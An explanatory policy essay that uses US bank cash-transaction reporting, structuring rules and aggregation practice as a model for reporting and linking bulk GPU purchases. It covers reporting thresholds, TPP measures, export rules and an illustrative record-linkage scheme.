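# Bank cash-transaction reporting as a model for flagging bulk GPU purchases

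## Cash reports at banks, and the case for reporting GPU sales

A currency transaction report (CTR) is a form that a US financial institution files with the Treasury when one person's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a business day. A similar rule for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most AI models, would require sellers to report any large sale. These reports might reveal that someone was gathering a great deal of computing power, but buyers might instead split their orders so that none was large enough to report. Bank customers have split cash deposits in this way for decades, so the banking record may help show how well GPU reporting would work.

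### One deposit, from the teller to the database

The CTR comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in October 1970. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a chapter of the agency's staff manual, Congress was responding to a growing number of reports that people were carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks. Despite its name, the act makes banks less secretive. Part of it addressed a worry that Americans were using other countries' bank secrecy laws to hide crimes. The rest created a paper trail for large movements of cash by requiring reports from banks and from people who carry money across the border. Opponents challenged the reports in court as an invasion of privacy and lost.

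The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, describes the filing process in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Suppose the manager of a restaurant hands a teller $12,000 in cash for the restaurant's account. The bank's software can raise an alert because the deposit is over $10,000, the reporting threshold Treasury set by regulation in 1972. The bank then checks the manager's identity. The manager is the conductor, the person who carries out the transaction, and the restaurant is the beneficiary, the party for whom the manager is acting. The bank collects names, addresses and taxpayer numbers, adds the details of the deposit, and files the form electronically with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports. The deposit goes through as usual, and the bank files the report even if it doesn't suspect anything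 is wrong.

The form then goes into a FinCEN database. Federal, state and local agencies that have signed an agreement with FinCEN can search it through a web portal, and a few federal agencies download the data and combine it with their own. An investigator who looks into the restaurant's owner two years later might find forty other deposits like the $12,000 one, or that a stranger has been depositing cash on the owner's behalf.

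Banks file CTRs based only on the amount of a transaction. The suspicious activity report (SAR), which Congress added in the 1990s, also requires judgement. A bank files one confidentially when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves illegal activity such as money laundering or tax evasion, even if the amount does not exceed $10,000.

Suppose the manager knows about the reporting threshold and deposits $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday to stay below it. No CTR is due, but the manager has committed structuring, which is splitting transactions to avoid a report. Structuring is a crime even if every dollar came from selling lunches, and a bank that spots the pattern has to file a SAR. If the manager had made both deposits on Monday, the bank would have had to file a CTR, because an aggregation rule requires it to add together cash transactions that it knows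 are by or for the same person on the same day. Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it, and the structuring ban and the SAR exist partly to make that risky.

### What a GPU is, and how it reaches a buyer

A GPU is a chip that performs a very large number of calculations at once. NVIDIA, the leading maker, says in its fiscal 2026 annual report that it first built GPUs for the virtual worlds of video games and films, and that their parallel design, with tens of thousands of computing cores, turned out to suit AI.

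Training an AI model means feeding it huge amounts of data and slightly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. In a data center, many chips share this work and must update one another several times a second as the weights change, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Developers use many chips because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory and because one chip would take far too long. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center GPUs, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Meta logged 54 days of that run, and 54 days of work on 16,384 GPUs equals about 2,400 years on one. Anyone who wants to train a model of that size needs thousands of GPUs, and purchase reports would be meant to detect purchases on that scale.

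GPUs reach their users by several routes. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* lists direct customers that include makers of graphics cards, distributors, server builders, cloud companies, AI developers and system integrators (firms that assemble complete installations). Many of these customers resell the GPUs. A gaming card usually passes from a card maker to a distributor, then a retailer, then a person at home. A data-center GPU usually arrives inside a server or a full rack. Owners can later resell either kind without telling the maker.

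For the quarter that ended in July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, of which $89.0 billion, or about 93%, came from its data-center business. Gaming cards and everything else brought in the remaining $7.2 billion, though gaming cards make up a larger share of cards sold than of revenue because they are much cheaper. Sales are also concentrated among a few customers. One direct customer accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026 and another for 14%, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

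A regulator could cover most of the market by putting a duty on a handful of firms, but those firms' direct customers are often not the users. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue it received from customers headquartered in Taiwan in fiscal 2026 was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. That NVIDIA has to estimate this share suggests it does not know exactly where all its products end up. Retailers and server builders sell to buyers closer to the end of the supply chain, but each sees only its own orders.

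### Training on cards in different places

For a long time, a buyer who scattered GPUs over many buildings could not have done much with them together, because ordinary training needs constant, very fast communication between chips. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) by the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Low-communication training removes much of this obstacle. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for a number of steps, as many as 500 in the original experiments, before sending out the accumulated change. The sites then merge their changes and continue training. Developers also compress the updates they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B*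 that they shrank each update more than 146-fold when training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Their model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a conventional data center, though it did worse on some other tests. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, counts the Covenant-72B training run as the largest published run of its kind.

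Covenant-72B is weak evidence about gaming cards, however, because each participant was expected to contribute at least eight B200s, which are data-center GPUs. Avraham and colleagues provide closer evidence. Over 40 days, they trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. To fit the model onto small cards, they split it into seven stages and had each machine hold only one. They also compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a comparable data-center setup. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, describes a method that lets each site work at its own speed, so that a slow or broken site does not hold up the rest. This would suit a collection of unequal hardware.

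All of these models are small next to the leading ones. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based training runs at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as a frontier model such as Grok 4. The computation used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Spreading training across many sites is also less efficient. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that the developer would need six times as much computation for the same result.

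I would be careful about taking that forecast as reassurance about purchases, because Epoch AI's doubt is mostly about whether networks of volunteers and small companies can assemble enough hardware.

 A single wealthy buyer would not have to recruit or trust strangers, and would face the shortage as a matter of shopping.

Distributed training makes purchase reports more useful but also easier to evade. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centers have attracted regulators because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. If the cards no longer have to be in one building, the sale becomes one of the few remaining points at which anybody could count them. But it also becomes easier for a buyer to split the orders, since the cards don't have to be brought together after delivery.

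### Where cash and GPUs are alike, and where they differ

Researchers have proposed bank-style duties for this industry. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed them for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and left open whether they should also cover hardware sellers. Rahman describes earlier proposals for a registry of who holds and transfers chips. No general duty to report GPU purchases inside the United States appears to exist, so any claim about how one would work is an inference from the banks, these proposals or arithmetic.

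Few people have an honest reason to handle $12,000 in cash in a day, and fewer still need a thousand data-center GPUs, which supports the comparison. Even so, by the 1990s banks were filing millions of CTRs, mostly on legitimate business, and Congress turned to exemptions to reduce the number. GPUs also have many innocent bulk buyers, including scientists who simulate molecules and financial firms that look for fraud. Still, orders for thousands of GPUs probably come from a much smaller group than large cash deposits do.

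The other similarity is that both businesses have direct information about the customer. A teller meets the person conducting the transaction, and a server builder has the buyer's name, payment and delivery address. But that customer may be acting for someone who stays hidden, whether by making a cash transaction for an undisclosed beneficiary or by buying GPUs as a straw buyer, in his own name for someone else. Smugglers have used front companies to obtain GPUs that US export rules deny them. Banks and GPU sellers also can't see a customer's dealings with their competitors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes the same gap among cloud companies, where a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the work over several others.

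GPUs could be easier to trace than cash, provided that someone records resales as well as first sales. Cash is interchangeable. A bank does not record banknotes' serial numbers when it takes a deposit, and the depositor has no claim to those particular notes. A GPU also has a serial number, and if the seller recorded it, an inspector who later found the card could trace it back to the sale.

Banks hold licences and answer to examiners. They must keep internal controls, train their staff, put someone in charge of compliance, pay for independent audits and verify who their customers are. A computer shop has no such compliance system, and neither does a person who sells used graphics cards online. But any business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report it on Form 8300, and IRS examiners check that it does. A shop that sold a server for $40,000 in banknotes would have to file a report.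 It would not have to if the buyer paid by bank transfer, because the form covers cash payments, regardless of what was sold.

A bank can also keep watching a customer's account after reporting a transaction. If the restaurant's activity looks odd after the $12,000 deposit, the bank can file a SAR. But a GPU seller may never hear from the buyer again. Egan and Heim similarly argue that nobody can recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, while a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

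Last, deposited money moves on, often through other accounts with their own records, so it makes some sense for a bank to count by the day. A GPU stays where it is and works for years, so what matters is how many cards a buyer has accumulated. Someone who buys 50 a month owns 1,200 after two years, though no single day's order would look remarkable.

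## What is counted and where the reporting line is drawn

Congress wanted cash-transaction reports that would be highly useful to investigators, and the Bank Secrecy Act left the dollar threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972. The Treasury has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, so the threshold is now worth about a seventh of its original value in real terms.

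Financial institutions filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, a rise of about 62%. GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. Banks also now use software that detects and adds up cash transactions better than tellers do, which increases the count. The move from cash to cards, especially during the pandemic, probably reduced it.

GAO also calculated how many reports institutions would have filed under other reporting lines. Doubling the line to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, so about 13.6 million of that year's reports concerned sums between $10,000 and $20,000. A line adjusted for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014, leaving at most about 2 million reports in 2023. If GPU orders follow a similar pattern, with many modest orders and a few enormous ones, the choice of line would largely determine how many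 reports a regulator receives but would have little effect on whether the largest orders are reported, unless buyers split them.

GAO estimates that 76% of the law enforcement agencies with direct access to CTRs think that raising the cash reporting threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations argued that it would become harder to prove that a suspect knew what the threshold was. The usage figures give these agencies some support. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of the reports above $50,000 that institutions had filed over the previous decade, compared with 2.2% of the smaller ones. But small reports are so numerous that agencies still opened more reports of $20,000 or less than larger ones, so a higher threshold would remove many reports of the kind that agencies open.

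Pressure to raise the $10,000 line has grown. The STREAMLINE Act, which Republican senators introduced in October 2025, would raise it to $30,000. In June 2026, House Republicans asked FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the lines for both CTRs and SARs (Orrick, 2026). Members of both parties pressed her again in July. She replied that senior Treasury officials might act, though FinCEN's pending rule proposal did not include the change (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying his department was considering a higher line (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). He also raised the possibility of taking into account how long a bank has known its customer. The general line was still $10,000 then, although some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico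 had to report cash transactions starting at $1,000 (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026).

### The cash report that shops already file

Form 8300, the report that other businesses file on cash, uses the same $10,000 threshold, but a shop must add up instalments for a purchase over 12 months. It has 15 days to file after the total exceeds that amount. If someone pays for a $24,000 server in three monthly bundles of $8,000, the second payment triggers the report. The shop records who paid and for whom, much as a bank does on a CTR.

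Card payments and wire transfers do not count because the form exists to record payments that would otherwise leave no record. The banks that handle a wire already know the sender and keep their own records. A cashier's check for more than $10,000 does not count either, because if the buyer paid cash for it, the bank that issued it should have filed a CTR. Smaller cashier's checks and money orders do count as cash in some retail sales, since a buyer could otherwise avoid the report by paying with several of them.

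Form 8300 shows that Congress can impose a reporting duty on ordinary shops. But the form would reveal almost nothing about large GPU purchases, because a company that orders $5 million of servers pays by wire rather than in cash. A GPU report would have to be based on what the buyer receives, whatever the method of payment, so it would need a unit for measuring the hardware.

### Dollars, cards or computing power

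The simplest unit for a seller is the dollar, since the total is already on the invoice. Suppose an H100 costs $30,000. The bank's $10,000 line would then make the sale of a single card reportable, and a regulator who wanted reports only on orders of at least 1,000 cards would set the line at $30 million. But if used H100s sold for $10,000, a buyer could get 3,000 of them for the same money. A server's price also includes memory, ordinary processors and networking equipment, so two buyers with identical bills may have bought very different amounts of computing power. And a seller can shift part of the price into a separate contract for installation or support.

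Counting cards avoids the problem of price, and an inspector can check the count against serial numbers. But a card count treats a gaming card and the best data-center GPU as equal. The count can also be ambiguous. NVIDIA's GB300 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so a limit of 1,000 GB300s could mean 1,000 GPUs or 2,000. In 2025 NVIDIA announced a future rack called NVL144. The rack held 72 GPUs by NVIDIA's earlier method, but the company had begun to count each piece of silicon inside the package separately. A company that benefits from a low count would have good reason to dispute such definitions.

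US export rules measure chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent a number, and shorter numbers are quicker to process but less precise. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, according to Shilov's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of the H100's.

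TPP is the best of these units for a mixed purchase because a seller can use it to add up gaming cards and data-center GPUs, and developers can now train models on both. But it leaves out memory and the connections between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 even though it has considerably more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models. TPP can also overstate how useful a new chip is for training. The B300 reaches 60,000 on 4-bit arithmetic, while developers have usually trained models at 8 or 16 bits. A B300 equals 3.8 H100s by TPP, but well under three at 16 bits.

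An H100-equivalent is the same kind of measurement in a more familiar form. If the regulator bases the conversion on TPP, it divides TPP by about 15,800, and all the faults of TPP remain. If it uses 16-bit speed or performance in a real training run, the B300 gets a lower number. Because the term doesn't specify a conversion method, a rule would need an official table that assigned a value to every GPU model. Small retailers would not have to calculate anything, but somebody would have to keep the table current, including for chips from small or foreign makers.

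### The lines that governments and researchers have drawn

The United States has already set quantity thresholds for chips, mostly for exports. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies in the top tier and, in the bottom tier, countries such as China, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. A country in the middle tier could receive 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. That is 15,800 TPP per GPU, the figure for an H100. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gave the cap as 50,000 GPUs, and offered to double it for governments that aligned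 their export controls with US ones.

The rule had a separate allowance for small buyers. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), all exporters combined could send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year without a licence. The White House gave the same number of GPUs and said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below it. Sales through distributors did not qualify, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a government notice to exporters.

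Before shipping anything under this allowance, the exporter had to obtain a signed certificate in which the recipient stated that it had not already used up its allowance. The exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of every shipment, however small. A shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, also required advance notice, and the recipient had to write to BIS as soon as it reached the annual limit. The 26.9 million TPP limit was therefore a ceiling on exports without a licence, and the closest equivalent to the bank's $10,000 threshold was the 3.2 million TPP level for advance notice. Elsewhere the rule set a certification level of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, which is close to the number on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B.

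Exporters have hardly had to comply with these requirements. On May 13, 2025, two days before full compliance was due, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it has not enforced the rule since. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS had not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations by mid-2026, though it planned to do so by the end of September. There is therefore no record of whether recipients told the truth on their certificates, or of how many shipments were just below 3.2 million TPP.

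The Commerce Department withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Its lowest tier would have covered shipments of up to 1,000 GB300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, while Fudan University gives the limit as fewer than 1,000 GB300s "or chips with equivalent computing capacity". The quoted phrase would make the limit a measure of computing power rather than a count of cards. If each GB300 is one GPU with a TPP of 60,000, the limit is equivalent to about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the earlier allowance. The thresholds for larger quantities were numbers of chips. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 would have needed government-to-government assurances, and investment in US data centers or security guarantees were being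 considered as conditions for 200,000 or more, according to Republic World (2026).

In the United States, the closest thing to a purchase report came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The initial reporting line was 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, with fast connections between the machines. The order did not specify a bit length, so the line was about 100,000 H100s for 16-bit operations or 50,000 for 8-bit operations. A buyer who kept the same cards in several buildings would not have crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

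The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), model legislation from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, would go further by combining hardware monitoring with a system of permits for powerful models. In *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section review of the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz supported monitoring hardware but asked whether the drafters could specify what counted as "high performance" AI hardware, which a seller would need to know first. The bill was more exact about training. A model entered its "medium-concern" tier at 10^24 operations in the final training run, and its developer had to register the plan beforehand.

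The 2025 version kept hardware monitoring and called for minimum standards for know-your-customer checks at AI data centers. It also exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025). A GPU seller usually has no way of knowing how much a developer spends on training, and a buyer who is still buying GPUs may not have spent anything on it yet.

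The lowest of these lines by far is in a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published in November 2025. It would place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two standard servers, under international monitoring. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence and would be far more intrusive than a purchase report. It would also cover chips people already have, so it would not depend on noticing the sale.

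These lines differ by a factor of several thousand. At 40% of its top 16-bit speed, a rough assumption for a training run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A buyer with 1,700 H100s, about the number covered by the 26.9 million TPP allowance, could perform 10^24 operations, the start of the 2024 bill's medium-concern tier, in about 17 days. The same buyer would need nearly five years to reach 10^26, the amount of training above which the Diffusion Rule controlled exports of a model's weights. With 16,000 H100s, it would take about six months. The allowance was therefore reasonable for a government worried about frontier models, as BIS was, but much too high for one that wanted to notice every developer in the medium-concern tier. It was also annual, so a recipient who used all of it three years running would have about 5,100 H100s.

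### How a fixed line drifts

A fixed reporting line for GPUs would go out of date much faster than the one for bank cash transactions. The table shows how many of each of three NVIDIA data-center GPUs fit under the Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million TPP. The last column shows how much computing power a line of 1,000 cards would allow.

| GPU and year of release | TPP per GPU | GPUs in 26.9 million TPP | Computing power of 1,000 GPUs, in H100-equivalents |
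|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 5,400 | 320 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| B300 (2025) | 60,000 | 450 | 3,800 |

A university that buys 600 of the latest GPUs in each generation would have stayed far below the reporting line of 26.9 million TPP with A100s (3 million in total) and H100s (about 9.5 million). Its B300s would total 36 million and require a report. Rising prices affected bank customers in the same way, but more slowly. The $10,000 line lost about six-sevenths of its value in 51 years, while the number of top GPUs that fit under the TPP line fell by more than nine-tenths in five. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic accounts for some of that fall, but even at 16 bits it is seven or eight times as fast as an A100. The rule's line for advance notice, 3.2 million TPP, has also become easier to reach. It used to take 25 servers of eight H100s each, and a single rack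 of 72 GB300 GPUs now exceeds it.

A line fixed in cards has the opposite fault. The university would never have to report, but neither would a company that bought 900 B300s, which have as much computing power as 3,400 H100s. The effect of a dollar line is harder to predict. General inflation would bring more buyers over it, as it did with cash, but cheaper computing would let each buyer acquire more power before reaching it. Computing has been getting cheaper much faster than other prices have been rising, so a dollar line, like a card line, would probably let buyers acquire more and more computing power without reporting it.

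A regulator could reset the reporting line each year as a multiple of the computing power that a typical university or company buys, which would keep ordinary buyers out of the database. A House bill known as the SCALE Act, *119 HR 8306*, would do something similar for exports. It would have the government assess each year what AI hardware an adversary can make for itself and set limits on chip sales accordingly.

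A reporting line that rises with ordinary purchases would not necessarily catch dangerous ones. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that AI algorithms are improving as well as chips, so developing a model with a particular dangerous capability takes less hardware over time. If better algorithms halved the computing power required for such a model, the regulator would have to halve the line to catch its developer. Ordinary purchases, meanwhile, would keep growing. A regulator who raised the line to exclude them would miss more and more projects capable of building such a model, while one who kept lowering it to catch those projects would eventually collect reports on small companies and hobbyists. Cash reporting has no real counterpart to this problem, since criminals did not learn to do ten times as much with the same $10,000.

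Whether the reporting threshold should rise or fall, the bank example suggests that giving an agency the power to change it is not enough. Treasury has been free to revise its threshold since 1972. In 2021 Congress ordered it to review the amount and report back by January 2022, and GAO found that it still had not done so as of July 2024. A GPU threshold left unchanged for that long would not have accounted for the move from the H100 to the chips that replaced it. An automatic annual adjustment, written into the original rule, would at least not depend on further action by an agency.

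## Adding up one buyer's purchases

A buyer can stay below any reporting threshold by placing smaller orders, unless somebody adds the orders together. Banks have had to add up a customer's cash transactions since 1987, when the Treasury wrote an aggregation rule for CTRs because customers were splitting their transactions.

### Three deposits, at one bank or at three

Suppose a woman deposits $4,000 in cash into her account at each of three branches of one bank on the same day. No single deposit exceeds $10,000, but if the bank knows that all three are hers, it has to treat them as one $12,000 transaction and file a CTR. If she takes the same cash to three different banks, each bank records only $4,000 and none files a CTR. The rule does not add transactions across banks, even if she split the cash to avoid the report, which is a crime.

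The bank adds up a customer's cash over one business day. Under the current *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), deposits made at night or over a weekend or holiday count toward the next business day. If the woman deposits $4,000 on each of Saturday, Sunday and Monday, her Monday total is $12,000 and the bank must report it. If she does the same on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, no CTR is due. The bank also totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day stays below the reporting threshold for both.

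A bank has to add up a customer's cash transactions across all its domestic branches, and a business that works through agents has to include their transactions too. In one ruling, FinCEN found that a licensed company had to file a report because it knew about two agents' transactions, even though neither agent knew about the other's. The total also depends on what counts as one institution. According to the IRS's *Examination Techniques For Bank Secrecy Act Industries* (2019), a corporation that owns three casinos under three licences has three institutions, so a customer could bring $4,000 to each without triggering a report. If the casinos shared one licence, they would have to add the three sums. A GPU rule would similarly need to define whether a distributor with several subsidiaries counts as one institution or several.

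The duty also depends on what the institution knows. Under the casino regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino is treated as knowing what any employee learns on the job, including from examining its books and logs. Casinos also review their records later to find totals that staff could not have recognised at the time. Gaming industry representatives told GAO that reviewing and adding up one day's reports usually takes 7 to 12 hours. A server seller has far fewer transactions and an invoice for each, so totalling its own customers' orders should be much easier.

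### Who brought the cash, and for whom

Banks have to add up cash by conductor as well as by beneficiary. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 into his personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into his employer's account. He is the conductor both times, so a bank that knows this must file a CTR for $11,000 and list both him and his employer as beneficiaries. The same rule applies if three employees each deposit $4,000 into a restaurant's account on the same day, because the restaurant has received $12,000, even though no employee deposited more than $10,000.

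The beneficiary is usually a customer of the bank, which already has a name and taxpayer number on file. The conductor may be a stranger, and many of the financial institutions GAO interviewed said that adding up transactions by conductor was a key challenge. A teller who takes $3,000 from an unknown man cannot know whether he will return that afternoon with $8,000. Some banks therefore identify the conductor of every cash transaction. One large bank does so for transactions of $500 or more, because that is how it reads the rule, and said it often collects information that never goes into a CTR. Three other large banks read the rule differently and don't collect conductors' details for transactions below $10,000. If the same stranger deposits $6,000 into each of two people's accounts, a bank with that policy may be unable to connect the deposits.

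FinCEN lets a bank tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" instead of naming the conductors, the people who carried out the transactions, if the bank identified none of them, every transaction was below $10,000 and at least one took place at a teller's window. An investigator can learn from such a report whose account received the money but not who brought it. Two banks suggested dropping the conductor total. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

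Adding up transactions can also make reports unwieldy. One large bank told GAO about CTRs with more than 750 parties, which it splits by region to fit all the details. Officials from some federal agencies, and from over half of the state and local agencies GAO interviewed, said that large aggregated reports can be hard to review and are not necessarily useful. Some of these reports combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money hard to trace.

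The access figures seem to contradict these officials. In fiscal 2023, agencies accessed 52.4% of the CTRs with more than 50 parties that institutions had filed over the previous decade, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs. But GAO warns that the higher rate may not mean the longer reports are more useful. Investigators search the database for names and other details, so a report with more names matches more searches.

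A rough calculation supports GAO's warning. If a typical report names two parties, an access rate of 2.3% means that each name has about a 1.2% chance of bringing up the report in someone's search. At that rate, a report with 64 names would come up about 52% of the time, even if it were no more useful than any other. The calculation is too simple, because it predicts an access rate of nearly 7% for reports with six parties, but agencies accessed only 4.3% of those with six to 50. Still, it suggests that the number of names alone could account for most of the gap.

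GPU sales have conductors and beneficiaries too. A system integrator may order servers for forty clients in a year. If a regulator added up sales by the firm that placed the order, it would combine all forty clients' purchases into one total, much like the CTRs with 750 parties. If it added them up only by end user, it could miss a purchasing agent who orders for five small companies that all belong to the same person. One solution would be to exempt registered resellers from the conductor total, provided that they report their own sales.

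### Linking the sales

The design below is only an illustration. It borrows from the CTR form, on which, as FinCEN explains in its filing instructions, a bank marks whether each person acted for himself, acted for somebody else, was the one for whom the transaction took place, or was a courier. A GPU sale record would need at least:

- the seller and the date of delivery
- the GPU model, the quantity and the serial numbers
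- the buyer's legal name and tax number
- the person who placed the order, and the end user if that is somebody else
- the account that paid
- the place where the GPUs will be installed, and any freight company that receives them first

The next step is record linkage, which means deciding which records under different names or addresses belong to the same person or group. A simple program could do it as follows:

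1. Put the entries into a standard form, so that "9 Dock St." and "9 Dock Street" match.
2. Link any two sales that have the same tax number, paying account or delivery site.
3. Put sales that are connected through a chain of links into one group. If the first sale matches the second and the second matches the third, all three belong together.
4. Convert each sale to H100-equivalents.
5. Each time a group makes a purchase, add up everything it has bought in the past 365 days, and flag the group if the total exceeds the reporting line.

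The total on day *t* is the sum of the quantities *qᵢ* for every sale *i* in the group whose date *dᵢ* satisfies *t* − 365 < *dᵢ* ≤ *t*.

The sales in this table are invented. All the GPUs are H100s, which makes the fourth step unnecessary, and the reporting line is 1,000.

| Sale | Date | Seller | Buyer and tax number | Paying account | Delivery site | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 3 Feb 2025 | A | Alder Labs, 101 | K | 2 Park Row | 200 |
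| 2 | 12 Jan 2026 | A | Alder Labs, 101 | L | 4 Mill Road | 400 |
| 3 | 2 Mar 2026 | B | Birch Compute, 202 | L | 9 Dock Street | 350 |
| 4 | 20 May 2026 | A | Cedar Analytics, 303 | M | 9 Dock Street | 300 |
| 5 | 15 Jun 2026 | C | Dogwood Research, 404 | N | 70 Hill Lane | 450 |
| 6 | 1 Jul 2026 | B | Elm Hospital, 505 | P | 1 Grid Way | 600 |
| 7 | 9 Aug 2026 | C | Fir Games, 606 | Q | 1 Grid Way | 500 |

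No single sale comes near 1,000. The program links Alder's two purchases by tax number, Alder to Birch because account L paid for both, and Birch to Cedar because both took delivery at 9 Dock Street. The group's total is 600 in January 2026. By March, the first purchase is more than a year old and no longer counts, but the total has risen to 750. In May it reaches 1,050, and the program flags the group.

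Seller A could not have worked this out alone. It sold to both Alder and Cedar, but nothing in its own records links them. They are connected through Birch, which bought from Seller B. Under a rule like the banks', which adds up transactions only within each institution, nobody would have filed a report. The program needs all three sellers' records, including sales below the reporting threshold, in what amounts to a central ledger.

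Suppose that one woman owns Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Dogwood has its own tax number, account and site, so the program treats it as a separate buyer of 450 GPUs. In fact, she has bought 1,500 in the past year. She also still has the 200 from February 2025, which probably work as well as they did when they dropped out of the total. A moving total can understate the holdings of anyone who buys slowly over several years. A buyer who takes 50 GPUs a month, for example, would never have a total above 600. A running count of holdings would avoid this, but the regulator would have to subtract resales and scrapped cards, and somebody would have to report those.

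The program also links two unrelated buyers, Elm Hospital and Fir Games. Both rent space in the data center at 1 Grid Way, so the program adds their purchases together and flags them as a single buyer of 1,100 GPUs.

The regulator could accept a shared tax number alone but require a second match for a shared account or address. This would separate the hospital from the games company, but it would also separate Alder from Birch and Birch from Cedar, since each pair shares only one detail. The program would then flag no one. A better program would weigh the matches. An address shared by two hundred tenants is weak evidence of a connection, so the record should include each tenant's room or cage. A payment from another company's account is much stronger evidence, unless the account belongs to a leasing firm that finances equipment for many companies.

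False links become harder to avoid as the database grows, because the program compares every buyer with every other. Ten thousand buyers form about 50 million pairs, so if the program wrongly linked one pair in a million, it would make about 50 false links. Most would not push a group over the threshold, but links can chain together, so one landlord or leasing firm could connect hundreds of unrelated buyers in a single group. An investigator would then have to read something like a CTR with 750 parties.

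FinCEN's guidance to banks starts from the opposite assumption, that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank can drop this assumption if what it learns in the ordinary course of business suggests otherwise, for instance if the companies share employees and an address, or if one company's account repeatedly pays another's bills. From then on, the bank adds their cash together. In FinCEN's example, two companies with one owner work from the same address and continually mix their funds. When one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank should file a CTR for $11,000.

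This presumption would suit GPU sales badly. For cash, it makes sense to ask whether two businesses operate separately, since a person may own an unrelated bakery and garage. But an owner whose two companies each hold 600 GPUs can decide at any time to use them all for the same training run, and with low-communication training methods she may not have to move them. A regulator interested in how much computing power one person controls would want to add up everything under common ownership, even if the companies seemed independent, so it would have to know who owned them.

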